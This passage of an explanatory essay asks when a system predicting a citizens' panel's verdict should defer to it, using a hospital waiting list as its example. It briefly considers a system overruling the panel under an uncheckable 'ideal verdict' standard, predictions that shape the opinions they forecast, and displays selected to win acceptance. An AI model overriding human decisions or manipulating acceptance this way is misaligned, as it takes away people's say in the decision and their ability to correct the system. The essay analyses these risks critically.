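A limit on the number of delays would prevent this, but it favors whoever prefers the outcome that applies when time runs out. If the managers' priority rule becomes permanent when the citizens' panel misses its deadline, the managers have little reason to give the panel its evidence promptly. The hospital could extend the deadline automatically whenever its own staff caused the delay. Making change too easy is also a risk. *Financial Engineering in Energy Markets*, a set of university lecture notes, suggests that politicians may change laws too soon because they follow current opinion and ignore the value of waiting. On this view, constitutions that make laws hard to change help correct this mistake.

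Finally, people may disagree about how hard a decision would be to undo. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* represents reversibility as a single number, and so does the table above. If managers say that a mistaken closure would cost 5 to put right and the unit's patients say 50, then by the same calculation the hospital should act now on the first figure and wait on the second. Both estimates may be honest, because the managers may be counting the cost of hiring new surgeons while the patients are counting the operations they would miss in the meantime.

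The waiting list raises the same problem. The hospital can quickly change its priority rule, but it can't reverse the old rule's effects on patients. It needs a provisional rule before the panel reports, so it can't leave this dispute to the panel. It could sensibly choose the rule whose effects are easiest to correct later. That might favour treating patients in severe pain first, since the hospital can still move up a patient who has waited too long but can't undo months of pain. However, a patient who has already waited a year could object that the hospital can't undo that wait either.

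## What can a system learn when the collective verdict is itself the standard?

The hospital could decide that the right priority rule is simply whatever the citizens' panel chooses. The panel then can't be wrong, and the deferral rule becomes simpler. A system should defer when h − c > p, where h and p are the human's and the system's chances of being right and c is the cost of asking. If the verdict defines the right answer, the panel's error rate is zero and h is 1. That leaves Chow's rule:

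p < 1 − c

Here p is the probability that the system's best prediction of the verdict is correct, and c is the query cost as a fraction of the harm from applying a rule the panel would reject. If that harm is $100 for each of 20,000 patients, the total is $2 million, so a $300,000 panel has a c of 0.15. Ignoring delay, the hospital should convene the panel if p is below 0.85, so managers who are 80 percent sure of the verdict should ask. The value-of-information calculation gave the same answer because a panel that can't be wrong provides perfect information.

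When the collective verdict is the standard, a system deciding whether to defer has to predict that verdict, and the probability that a view will win differs from the share of people who hold it. Suppose 60 percent of residents favour putting severe pain first. If a panel of 100 residents drawn at random votes without discussion, there is about a 97 percent chance that a majority will choose "pain first". If only 52 percent of residents favour it, the chance is about 62 percent. Residents disagree in both cases, but at a threshold of 0.85 the hospital needs to ask the panel only in the second. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes a similar point about questions with right answers that don't depend on the vote, where the share of judges who agree can understate the majority's chance of being right, as in Condorcet's calculation.

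### Which verdict is the standard?

A second panel drawn from the same residents might have decided differently. Suppose 80 percent of the panels the hospital could draw would choose "pain first", and the system has correctly estimated this. If the standard is the verdict of the panel that actually meets, the system can predict it with only 80 percent confidence, so the hospital should convene the panel. But if the standard is the verdict most panels would reach, the system already has the answer, and a newly convened panel would get it wrong one time in five.

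The standard could also be an ideal verdict, meaning what the panel would decide if it had all the relevant facts, plenty of time and made no mistakes in reasoning. A real panel may or may not reach it. In each row of this table, p is the system's chance of matching that row's standard:

| Standard | Panel's chance of matching it | Ask when | Threshold if c = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This panel's verdict | 1 | p < 1 − c | 0.85 |
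| Most common verdict of many panels | s, the share of panels that reach it | p < s − c | 0.65 if s is 0.8 |
| Ideal verdict | h, usually unknown | p < h − c | 0.60 if h is 0.75 |

The hospital could estimate s by putting the same question to several panels, though this would be expensive. More panels would not reveal h, because if every panel hears the same misleading witness, 95 percent of them might agree on a verdict that none would have reached with better evidence.

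The choice of standard also affects who has authority. A system can never be more reliable than the panel if the panel's own verdict is the standard. It can be under either of the other standards, and when it is, it should keep its own answer even if asking is free. A designer who chooses the ideal verdict therefore allows the system to overrule the panel based on an estimate of h that nobody can check. The actual verdict seems the safer standard for a machine, although it makes the panel's verdict binding even when that verdict is due to chance.

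Philosophers disagree about whether a collective decision can be wrong. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls describes pure procedural justice, where no independent test of the outcome exists and a fair procedure makes its result fair, as in a series of fair bets. He contrasts this with a criminal trial, which can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. He puts law-making in the same category as the trial, so his view doesn't clearly support treating the panel as infallible.

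Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that democratic procedures can track an independent truth better than chance, and that this is partly why their decisions bind people even when the decisions are wrong. On this view, the hospital might have to follow a verdict it has good reason to think is wrong. The deferral rule can't represent such a duty, because it depends only on the panel's accuracy.

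Revel and Pénigaud argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. For example, a secret vote can give a different result from a public one, because secrecy protects members from pressure while a public vote holds them to account. If they are right, "the most common verdict of many panels" has no meaning until someone has fixed the remit, the evidence and the way members vote.

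### How many verdicts would it take?

Even under the simplest standard, the hospital has to check the system's predictions against real verdicts. If the system were wrong about 10 percent of verdicts, it would match n in a row with a probability of 0.9ⁿ. This first drops below 5 percent when n is 29. It therefore takes 29 matches in a row to rule out more than 10 percent disagreement with 95 percent confidence. A single miss raises the number considerably:

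| Disagreement to rule out | Verdicts needed with no misses | Verdicts needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15% | 19 | 30 |
| More than 10% | 29 | 46 |
| More than 1% | 299 | 473 |

A panel that hears two questions a year would take more than 14 years to produce 29 verdicts and about 150 years to produce 299. The questions would also have to be comparable, because a verdict on missed appointments is a poor test of whether the system can predict a verdict on pain. No assembly produces that many verdicts on comparable questions. A larger panel doesn't help, because a hundred members who settle one question still supply only one verdict. Because of selective feedback, the hospital would also have to send the panel some questions that the system would otherwise decide alone.

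The hospital could accept weaker evidence. If the managers start by treating every match rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, five matches in a row raise the expected rate to 6/7, or about 86 percent, just above the 85 percent threshold. But this result depends heavily on the starting assumption, and a more sceptical manager would want a longer run of matches.

This kind of check works well when labels are cheap. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had language models judge which of two texts people would prefer. A model answered only if it was confident enough that its choice matched that of the majority of people who labelled the data. Otherwise it passed the case to a stronger model, and the strongest could abstain. Jung and colleagues set the confidence thresholds using 500 labelled comparisons and a more general version of the calculation above.

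In a test on summaries, the target was 90 percent agreement with people. The system answered 56 percent of cases and met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold that just reached 90 percent agreement on the labelled comparisons and left no margin for chance, met the target in fewer than half of the splits.

### Learning from people who disagree

Language researchers often work on questions that have no independent right answer, such as whether a comment is hateful or a reply is ironic. They usually collect a few people's labels for each of thousands of items, treat the majority label as correct, and train a model to predict it. This is probably the closest machine learning comes to using a collective verdict as the standard.

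Majority labels make calibration hard to interpret. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) tests an ideal model that knows exactly how people split on every item. The items were pairs of sentences, and for each pair 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. The model's top answer always matched the majority, so it was 100 percent accurate, but its average confidence was only about 75 percent. Its calibration error by the usual measure was therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model.

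Baan and colleagues conclude that calibration against the majority is the wrong test when people really disagree. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe opinion, but a hospital that has to predict a majority verdict needs the probability of that verdict, which is different from the vote share. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains that for the two to match, options chosen by 60 percent of people would have to be right 60 percent of the time. But when the majority defines the right answer, those options are always right.

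Conversely, people can mistake high confidence in a collective verdict for wide agreement. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, made an artificial data set in which people split 70 to 30 on one group of items. They then adjusted a model's confidence to fit the majority labels. Its calibration error against the majority fell from 3.3 to 1.1 percent, but its error against the label of a randomly chosen person rose from 6.3 to 9.6 percent. A hospital could correctly report that it was 97 percent sure of a verdict and lead the public to think that nearly everyone agreed.

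Tao and colleagues fit the model's confidence to individual labels to predict what individual people would say. Using one randomly chosen label per item worked about as well as using the full split of labels. Chance differences between people average out over thousands of items, but would not over a handful of verdicts.

Other researchers predict how annotators will disagree. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a competition in which teams predicted either how annotators would split on each item or how each annotator would label it. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, used a language model to predict both. They gave it examples of a person's earlier labels, asked it to predict that person's label for a new item, and combined the predictions for everyone who had labelled the item. Their estimates of the split were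 competitive with other teams' estimates.

The organisers scored each predicted split by its distance from the observed one, which often came from very few people. The irony data, for example, had about five labels per item. If 60 percent of all potential annotators would call a reply ironic, the majority of a random five would call it not ironic about 32 percent of the time. So some of a model's apparent error comes from chance in who labelled the item.

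Gordon and colleagues' test of jury learning comes closer to predicting a verdict. They predicted the average toxicity rating, on a scale from 0 to 4, that ten particular people had given each of 550 comments. The predictions were off by 0.27 on average, while a standard classifier was off by 0.41 when it predicted combined ratings. This is evidence that a system can predict what a particular group will say. Their system also reports how many of its simulated juries would disagree, which is an estimate of s, but nobody convened those juries to check. The ten people rated the comments separately, so the test doesn't show whether the system would predict a verdict reached after discussion.

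A model can also abstain on contested items. In *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024), one model predicts the majority label and another estimates how people's labels would split. The system abstains if the two predictions are far apart, and in most versions it is also more likely to abstain when the first model is unsure. On pairs of sentences, the best versions could answer about 36 percent of items at 90 percent accuracy, compared with 8 percent for a plain confidence threshold. On the main hate speech test, they did no better than the threshold overall.

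"Accuracy" here still means agreement with the majority label, and the sentence test had only 312 items. To estimate the split, the method needs either about 100 labels per item or annotators who have each labelled more than 2,000 items. A hospital that used it to decide when to convene the panel might refer too many questions, because people can be divided 60 to 40 on a question whose verdict is easy to predict.

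### When the system shapes the opinions it consults

All these checks require that the system have no influence on the labels used to test it. With so few real verdicts, the hospital might be tempted to also train on the system's unchallenged decisions as if the panel had made them, but then a mistaken prediction would count as evidence that it was correct.

Keswani and colleagues simulated a similar loop, in which the system trains on its own experts' answers. In one test, each of two experts was always right about one group of cases and right only 20 percent of the time about the other. The system was 60 percent accurate when it started with no information about which expert suited which group, and it reached 92 percent in one run when it started with a weak hint. They could measure this difference only because they had created the right answers themselves, whereas a hospital training a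 system this way would see only that the system agreed with the hospital's own records.

The system can also influence the residents from whom the hospital draws its panels. Suppose 55 percent of them favour "pain first" and 45 percent favour "longest wait first". The system wrongly predicts that a panel would choose "longest wait first", and the hospital provisionally adopts that rule. Each year, one in ten of the rule's remaining opponents gets used to it and comes to support it. After three years, opposition has fallen from 55 to 40 percent. A panel convened then would probably endorse the rule, and the hospital would record the system's prediction as correct.

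If the system had predicted "pain first" instead, opposition to that rule would have fallen from 45 to 33 percent, and a panel would probably have endorsed it, making that prediction come true too. A run of 29 matches could therefore reflect the system's influence instead of its accuracy, and the hospital couldn't tell which from a longer run. Leitão and colleagues list this problem, known as performative prediction, among those that learning to defer does not model.

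Some of this influence may be legitimate. Residents who have lived with a rule for three years know more about its effects, and a panel should be able to use that knowledge. Experience could also turn people against the rule. Revel and Pénigaud point out that people's preferences always depend partly on the options they think they have, on history and on the media. So the hospital can't find opinions that nothing has influenced, and a rule written by its managers would also shape opinion.

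The hospital can still try to measure the effect. It could survey residents before a provisional rule begins, and record the system's prediction at the same time. If it has two similar sites, it could apply a different provisional rule at each, chosen at random, and survey residents again a year later. With 100 people surveyed at each site, a ten-point difference in support could easily be due to chance, so it would need perhaps 1,000 at each. Patients at the two sites would also get different treatment in the meantime, which would be easier to defend if the managers didn't know which rule the public would prefer.

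## What does a collective decision give besides an answer?

If the hospital could predict the citizens' panel's verdict perfectly, it would never convene the panel under the deferral rule. Even if it were only 97 percent sure of the verdict, and applying a rule the panel would reject did $2 million of harm, the panel's answer would be worth at most $60,000, while the panel costs $300,000. As the system's predictions of the public's decisions improve, the public therefore makes fewer of those decisions itself.

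Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, which Revel and Pénigaud discuss, presents an extreme version of this idea. A computer called Multivac interviews one citizen and then decides who will run the country for the next year. Many people would object to Multivac even if it always chose the candidate who would have won an election. The value-of-information rule can't represent their objection, because it gives an answer value only if the answer might change the decision.

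### Why a correct prediction might not be enough

A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask him. Even if she is right, only his agreement gives her permission to operate. The panel's verdict might similarly give the hospital an authority that a forecast of the verdict can't.

Revel and Pénigaud argue that people can consent to a procedure only if they understand it. Anyone can see how a vote works and that each person's vote counts once, but nobody can easily inspect how a language model turns thousands of comments into a verdict. In their view, voters also share control of the result equally and can hold officials responsible for it. A language model can produce a plausible reason for any decision, but nobody can hold it responsible. Revel and Pénigaud also warn that a ruler who claims to embody exactly what the people want can use that claim to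 silence opponents.

Some of these arguments apply to current language models more than to prediction in general. A short, published forecasting formula with a long record of success might be easier to understand than many voting systems. And if the hospital's managers adopt a forecast as their rule, residents can still hold the managers responsible. The argument about control is harder to answer, because the managers choose whether to follow the forecast, however accurate it is, and the residents cannot make them.

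Discussion also changes the people who take part. Suppose most residents favour "longest wait first", but the system correctly predicts that a panel would choose "pain first" after hearing the evidence. If the hospital adopts "pain first" without convening a panel, it imposes a rule that most residents oppose and justifies it by a discussion that never took place. A real panel has the same problem on a smaller scale, since only its members hear the evidence, but they can explain to their neighbours why they changed their minds. Revel and Pénigaud add that an assembly becomes a group that takes responsibility for its proposals, and no such group exists when software produces the verdict.

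An economist could accept all this and reply that these benefits still have a price. Surgeons operate on unconscious patients when waiting for them to wake would be dangerous, so even the need for consent can give way when asking costs too much. On this view, the hospital should convene the panel if

(1 − p) × H + L > C

where p is the chance that the prediction is right, H is the harm from applying a rule the panel would reject, C is the panel's cost, and L is the value of having the panel actually decide. If the hospital is 97 percent sure of the verdict, L has to exceed $240,000, or $12 for each of the 20,000 patients. With a perfect prediction, it has to exceed $15 a patient. Whether that is too much to pay for a say in the rule is a question people can at least discuss.

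### The price of being outvoted

Buchanan and Tullock put a price on consent in a model they published in 1962. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine someone choosing how many members of a group must agree before the group can act. The person makes this choice in advance, without knowing who will be on the winning side of each decision, and considers two costs:

- External costs are the harm the person expects from decisions that go against their interests. These costs fall as the number who must agree rises. They reach zero under unanimity, because the person can then block anything harmful.
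- Decision costs are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. These costs rise with the number who must agree.

If k is the number of members who must agree, the best rule is the k that minimises E(k) + D(k), the sum of the external and decision costs. Suppose a panel of nine will settle a series of questions about the waiting list. Most are ordinary questions about priority, but a few could remove someone from the list altogether. The costs to each member might be as follows:

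| Members who must agree | Decision cost | External cost, ordinary questions | Total | External cost, removal from the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 80 | 82 | 400 | 402 |
| 3 | 6 | 50 | 56 | 300 | 306 |
| 5 | 12 | 28 | 40 | 220 | 232 |
| 7 | 24 | 10 | 34 | 130 | 154 |
| 9 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The panel should require seven votes for ordinary questions and all nine to remove someone from the list. A simple majority has no special status in this model. Buchanan and Tullock similarly expect people to want near unanimity when a decision could take away established rights. They also note that people may prefer not to let the group decide such matters. If leaving removals to each patient and their doctor would cost members only 60, the panel shouldn't decide them.

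In this example, decision costs rise from 24 to 90 when the rule changes from seven votes to all nine. Buchanan and Tullock explain why in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the same book. When seven votes are enough, the others can do without a member who asks for too much, but any member can hold up a unanimous decision to get a larger share of the benefit. Some towns avoid this by requiring objections from 20 percent of nearby property owners to block a zoning change, so that one stubborn owner can't block it alone.

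The same chapter describes a paradox similar to the one about perfect prediction. If the common good were easy to work out and everyone wanted to promote it, there would be little reason to use slow, laborious democratic institutions rather than let one person decide everything. Buchanan and Tullock's case for those institutions therefore depends on people having different interests. An accurate forecast doesn't remove these differences, so members who would lose a vote by seven to two lose just as much if the hospital predicts the vote and acts on it.

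A unanimity rule protects members by letting each of them refuse. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock suggest that if reaching decisions took almost no time or effort, a rational person would always want unanimous consent. Software that made negotiation much easier would therefore be a reason to require more people's agreement.

However, in the model, consent matters only as protection against harm. Someone sure the group would never act against their interests would therefore have no reason to want a say. The model leaves out authority and shared responsibility, which are central to Revel and Pénigaud's argument.

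### Real, simulated and stored agreements

Contractualism is the view that people who want different things should act on terms they would all agree to under fair conditions. The people an AI system affects can rarely meet to negotiate. Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) that the system should approximate such an agreement with methods that take less effort, and use more demanding ones when accuracy matters more.

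Their methods differ in where an agreement comes from and what it covers. It can come from real people, a simulation, or a stored result of earlier bargaining. It can cover a single case, the weight to give each person's welfare, or a general rule.

| Source of the agreement | Single case | Weights on welfare | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | Those affected negotiate | Public health bodies negotiate how to share limited resources | A legislature negotiates a law |
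| Simulation | Model what each party would say and accept | Work out how much an action would seem to value each person | Imagine everyone following the rule, then everyone ignoring it |
| Stored result | Follow a similar past case | Apply weights agreed earlier | Apply an existing rule |

Real negotiation over a single case is closest to the ideal and costs the most, while applying an existing rule costs the least. To choose a method m, the system maximises

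E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C(m)]

where Δu is how much each of the N people gains compared with having no agreement, and C(m) is the cost of the method. Multiplying the gains favours agreements that benefit everyone, because the product is zero if anyone gains nothing.

Suppose the hospital has to balance patients in severe pain against patients who have waited a long time:

| Method | Gain for patients in pain | Gain for long waiters | Product | Cost | Net benefit |
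|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored rule | 2 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Simulated bargaining | 4 | 6 | 24 | 5 | 19 |
| Citizens' panel | 5 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 5 |

The hospital should simulate. If every gain were five times as large, the net benefits would be 399, 595 and 605, and the hospital should convene the panel instead.

One problem with this formula is that the product of the gains isn't in the same units as the cost. Suppose the hospital measures the original gains and costs in units a twentieth of the size. Every gain and cost becomes 20 times as large, so each product becomes 400 times as large. The panel's net benefit is then 9,600 and the simulation's 9,500, so the panel comes out ahead although only the units have changed. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to formalise their idea, and using the Nth root of the product would fix this.

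They tested part of the idea on language models, using 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In the 120 easy cases, the parties would agree to follow a common rule. In the 120 hard ones, breaking the rule would benefit everyone. For example, an agent might have to decide whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when it can't contact the collaborator who owns it.

Levine and colleagues prompted the models in four ways. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did badly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but used the most computation. Models told to choose between the two methods, based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, tended to use rules for easy cases and simulation more often for hard ones. They were highly accurate and used a moderate amount of computation. With a minimal prompt, the models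 used little computation and were reasonably accurate, but did worse on the hard cases. Choosing a method helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

The experiment shows that a prompt can get a model to spend more effort where it helps, but not that simulated agreements match real ones. Nobody actually negotiated. Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers based on what they thought the parties would agree to, so a model that simulates an agreement is likely to do well.

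They leave open when a system should convene real people, what it should ask them and how they should negotiate. Their formula doesn't settle this, because real bargaining scores higher only if it leads to a better arrangement. If a simulation always reached the same agreement as the panel, the simulation would always score higher. The hospital could avoid this by counting the value people place on being asked as part of their gains, but it would need evidence of how much they value it.

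### Do people accept decisions more readily when citizens take part?

In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) tested this with 1,309 people in Ireland, where mini-publics have considered abortion and same-sex marriage. Participants said whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week, then read about a fictional decision that always went against them. Either parliament or a referendum made the decision. In some versions, a mini-public had first made a recommendation, which the decision either followed or overturned.

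Participants rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result, both on scales from 0 to 10. These are the average effects:

| Feature of the process | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-public whose advice was followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Mini-public whose advice was overturned | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

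The referendum had the largest effect, perhaps because everyone could vote. Overturning the mini-public's advice removed most of its benefit, but participants didn't rate the process as worse than one without a mini-public. Whether parliament or the voters had overturned the advice made no clear difference. The benefits appeared mainly among people with little trust in politicians. For people with high trust, a mini-public had no effect, even when the final decision followed its advice.

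The design makes it hard to isolate the effect of following a mini-public's advice. Participants always lost, so the mini-public had disagreed with them whenever its advice was followed and agreed with them whenever it was overturned. People may find it easier to accept a loss when a group of ordinary citizens also disagreed with them. Germann and colleagues found no sign that participants had simply changed their minds about basic income. Only about 40 percent could later recall the process and outcome exactly, though the results were similar for that group.

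The scenario also involved only one recommendation, but real panels often make many. The French government rejected 53 percent of the proposals from its citizens' convention on climate and modified another 37 percent. Germann and colleagues suggest that repeatedly ignoring such advice could cause a backlash, which their experiment couldn't detect.

The make-up of a panel seems to matter less. During Luxembourg's citizens' assembly on climate in 2022, researchers surveyed about 2,250 residents and gave most of them one fact about its members. Some learned that people without higher education made up 36 percent of the assembly but 46 percent of the population. None of these facts clearly changed how willing residents were, on average, to accept the assembly's proposals. Among people who had been sceptical or neutral, learning that the assembly had the right share of Luxembourg nationals raised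 acceptance from 5.9 to 6.4 out of 10. Among people who had been positive, some facts about unequal representation lowered acceptance. The researchers compared many subgroups, so a few of these differences could be due to chance.

Fulay and colleagues tested whether software could make people more willing to accept losing a vote. They recruited 181 online workers in the United States to vote on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some participants first spoke to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Some also saw a display of other participants' predicted views and could listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

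Among people who had not been interviewed, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and willingness to abide by the decision by 0.34, though the willingness result was less certain. The interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on most of the other measures. It also weakened the display's effect on trust, to about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing.

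These results show a risk in using acceptance to measure legitimacy. Fulay and colleagues selected whose views each participant saw so that the display would match the announced result. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a group that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a group that mostly supported it. Participants trusted the outcome more after seeing a display arranged to justify it. Selecting the views was reasonable in an experiment about losing, but a hospital could use the same method to win acceptance for a rule its managers had already chosen.

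None of these experiments compared a real panel with an accurate prediction of its verdict. To measure L directly, researchers could tell everyone about the same rule and vary only whether a panel had chosen it or the hospital had correctly predicted that a panel would.

### Three ways to include this value in a model

The hospital could use the formula with L to count the value of a real decision as an added benefit. This fits easily into the deferral rule, and managers would have to compare the panel with other uses of the money. The hospital could also set a lower L for a panel whose advice it might ignore, in line with the Irish results.

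The main difficulty is choosing L. The experiments measured acceptance in points on a scale, and nobody knows how many dollars a point is worth. Managers who don't want a panel could choose a low figure. If L represents acceptance alone, the hospital may also find it cheaper to win acceptance with a persuasive display than with a panel. Whatever the figure, a high enough cost of asking the panel will outweigh it. People who think the panel has a right to decide will reject that reasoning, just as a patient would if a surgeon skipped asking him because she was busy.

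A second option is to require that certain decisions always go to the panel, however well the system can predict the verdict. Buchanan and Tullock's model gives some support for this when a decision could severely harm the people who lose. With a fixed list, the hospital also doesn't have to argue about L each time.

But a requirement with no exceptions means waiting for consent however much harm the delay causes. If the panel can hear two questions a year and four are on the list, two have to wait, and the patients affected by those two remain under provisional rules that no panel has approved. An exception for emergencies would help, but managers could then call inconvenient decisions emergencies. They could also keep a decision off the list by misdescribing it, for example by calling a new priority rule a software update.

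The third option is to set a minimum rate of real consultation. If the hospital makes 20 rule changes a year, it could choose two by lottery and send them to the panel. This keeps the burden of consultation predictable. As with the lottery for a single panel slot, it also means the panel sometimes tests a rule that the managers were sure about.

The objection is that consent to one rule doesn't carry over to another. If the panel decides how to treat missed appointments, patients in severe pain still have no say in the rule that affects them. A lottery could also lead the hospital to spend $300,000 on a trivial question while the system decides a serious one. The hospital could give serious questions a better chance of being drawn, but someone would then have to judge which ones are serious.

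For the waiting list, combining a small set of required decisions with a lottery for the others seems better than relying on L alone. The required set would protect the people with the most to lose, and the lottery would sometimes catch a decision that managers had wrongly left out of it. The panel would also need the power to change the set, because otherwise the managers could still choose which decisions require anyone's consent.

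## Can a poll or a citizens' panel stand in for a full collective decision?

Even if the hospital sends its most serious rules to the citizens' panel, for the other rules it needs a cheaper guide to public opinion, such as a telephone poll. The panel is also a proxy, in that its hundred or so members decide for every resident the hospital serves. Whether a poll or a panel is good enough depends on what the hospital wants to estimate.

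### Three different targets

A proxy might estimate what people think now, what they would think after learning about and discussing the question, or how they would decide in a binding vote. Suppose 55 percent of residents favour "pain first" today, but only 45 percent would after a weekend of evidence and discussion. If the hospital held a binding vote tomorrow, and 40 percent of current supporters and 55 percent of current opponents took part, "pain first" would lose with 47 percent. A perfect poll today would show 55 percent support, which is correct for current opinion but gives the wrong winner both for opinion after discussion and for the vote.

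*The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) makes a similar distinction. A panel has input representativeness if its members start with the same views as the population. It has output representativeness if its decision matches what the whole population would decide after a similar process. Nobody can check output representativeness directly, because the whole population never goes through the process. A binding vote produces a result that anyone can check, but it also depends on turnout, the wording of the question and the share of votes needed to win.

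### Sampling error

If 55 percent of residents favour an option, each randomly chosen person has a 0.55 chance of favouring it. Condorcet's sum then gives the chance that a majority of the sample favours it too. With a coin toss to settle ties, the results are:

| People asked | Chance that the sample shows the right majority |
|---|---|
| 40 | 74% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

The median panel in the OECD's database has 40 members, according to Spada and Peixoto, and three-quarters have fewer than 78. Panels of this size are fairly reliable when public opinion is lopsided, but on a close question a panel of 40 could easily start out with a majority that differs from the public's. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed the idea of a mini-public, suggested about 1,000 members.

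### Who accepts the invitation

These figures are calculated as if everyone invited takes part, but most people decline. Only 3 percent of those invited to Belgium's G1000 agreed to attend, and 70 percent of those selected turned up. For British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform, the corresponding rates were 7 and 63 percent. The median acceptance rate in the OECD's database is 4 percent.

Organisers count acceptance in different ways. For a British assembly on Brexit in 2017, the organisers contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool for selection. The acceptance rate was 55 percent if it counts everyone who expressed interest, or 23 percent if it counts only those who agreed to enter the pool.

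Refusals don't bias a panel if they are unrelated to people's views. But suppose 4 percent of the residents who favour "pain first" accept the hospital's invitation, and 6 percent of those who favour "longest wait first", perhaps because people who have waited a long time are keener to take part. Support for "pain first" would then be 45 percent among those who accept, compared with 55 percent among all residents. A random panel of 100 drawn from those who accept would start with the wrong majority about 85 percent of the time, and enlarging the panel to 1,000 would make that outcome almost certain.

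The hospital could select members so that the panel matches the population on age, gender and education. This helps only if those traits explain the difference in views, and a small panel can't match many traits at once. Spada and Peixoto calculate that for gender and four other traits, each divided into five equal groups, a panel needs 1,250 people to include at least one person of every combination.

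Many people also refuse to answer polls, but pollsters can give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. This corrects only for traits they can measure. Weighting a panel the same way would mean counting some members' votes more than others', which would be hard to defend.

### A panel is only one discussion

Once panel members start talking, their opinions are no longer independent. One persuasive speaker can sway the whole panel, and adding more people doesn't remove that effect. Spada and Peixoto therefore recommend treating each panel as a single group in an experiment and averaging the results of several panels.

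Suppose differences between discussions make final support vary by about 10 percentage points from one panel to the next, even when the members start out with the same views. A single panel of 1,000 would then have a typical error of about 10 points, nearly all of it from the discussion. Splitting the same number of people into ten separate panels of 100 and averaging the results would reduce the typical error to 3.5 points. Averaging works when every panel votes on the same options, but it is much harder when each panel writes its own proposals, because there may be nothing comparable to average.

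Organisers sometimes require 80 percent of a panel's members to agree, on the theory that such a large majority leaves room for error. But if the panel lacks the people who would have raised the best argument against a proposal, the rest may support it almost unanimously. The requirement also makes it harder to change anything, even when most of the public wants a change.

### What happened when the public voted

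A few assemblies' recommendations later went to a referendum. Ireland's assembly considered the constitution's ban on nearly all abortions, which lasted until 2018. In Canada, British Columbia and Ontario each asked an assembly whether to replace the system in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins. British Columbia's assembly recommended the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates in larger districts. Ontario's recommended a mixed system, in which people vote for both a local candidate and a party.

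| Assembly | Support in the assembly | Support in the referendum |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2017 | 87% for changing the abortion article | 66% (2018) |
| British Columbia, 2004 | 95% for its proposal | 58% (2005), with 60% needed; 39% (2009) |
| Ontario, 2007 | 92% for its proposal | 37% (2007) |

The Irish assembly was right about the majority but greatly overestimated its size. In another ballot, 64 percent of its members supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. That is close to the 66 percent in the referendum, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the referendum was about whether to repeal the article and let parliament legislate. Polls during the campaign also showed repeal ahead, so a much cheaper proxy would have predicted the same winner.

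In British Columbia, a majority of voters backed the citizens' assembly's proposed voting system in 2005, but the proposal failed because the government required 60 percent. Four years later, support for the same voting system had fallen by 19 percentage points. An AI system trained to match "the public's decision" would have had quite different results to match in the two years.

The assembly was on the same side as most voters in two of the four referendums. A proxy that agreed with voters 80 percent of the time would still match two or fewer out of four nearly one time in five, so this record can't establish whether assemblies are good predictors. The four votes also aren't independent, and governments chose which recommendations to put to the public. An assembly's recommendation can also influence voters, which would make it look like a better forecast than it was.

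The Canadian assemblies may also have chosen what voters would have chosen after the same preparation. Assembly members spent months studying electoral systems, unlike most voters, so Ontario voters' rejection of the proposal doesn't rule this out. The two assemblies recommended different systems despite starting from the same one. With only one assembly in each province, it is impossible to tell whether this reflects chance in the discussions or real differences between the provinces.

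A panel's recommendation can also be a poor guide to the public vote when the proposal is reworded before it reaches voters. In March 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes on family and care that followed an assembly on gender equality. The government had written its own wording instead of using the assembly's, but some commentators still took the defeat as evidence against assemblies.

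### How much discussion changes opinion

Deliberative polls are a better test of how considered opinion differs from current opinion, because they ask the same people the same questions before and after a discussion. People's views can also change because of the news, or because they have already taken the survey. Researchers therefore survey a control group that doesn't take part in the discussion and subtract its change from the participants' change.

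The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) describes a poll it ran with Meta in November 2025, in which 319 Americans discussed glasses with a built-in AI system. These are some of the results:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| The user controls when the AI processes the surroundings, and it captures only on request | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| The AI works out what to capture, but interrupts to ask permission | 41.3% | 46.0% |
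| The AI decides what to capture by itself | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| No rules on using the glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |

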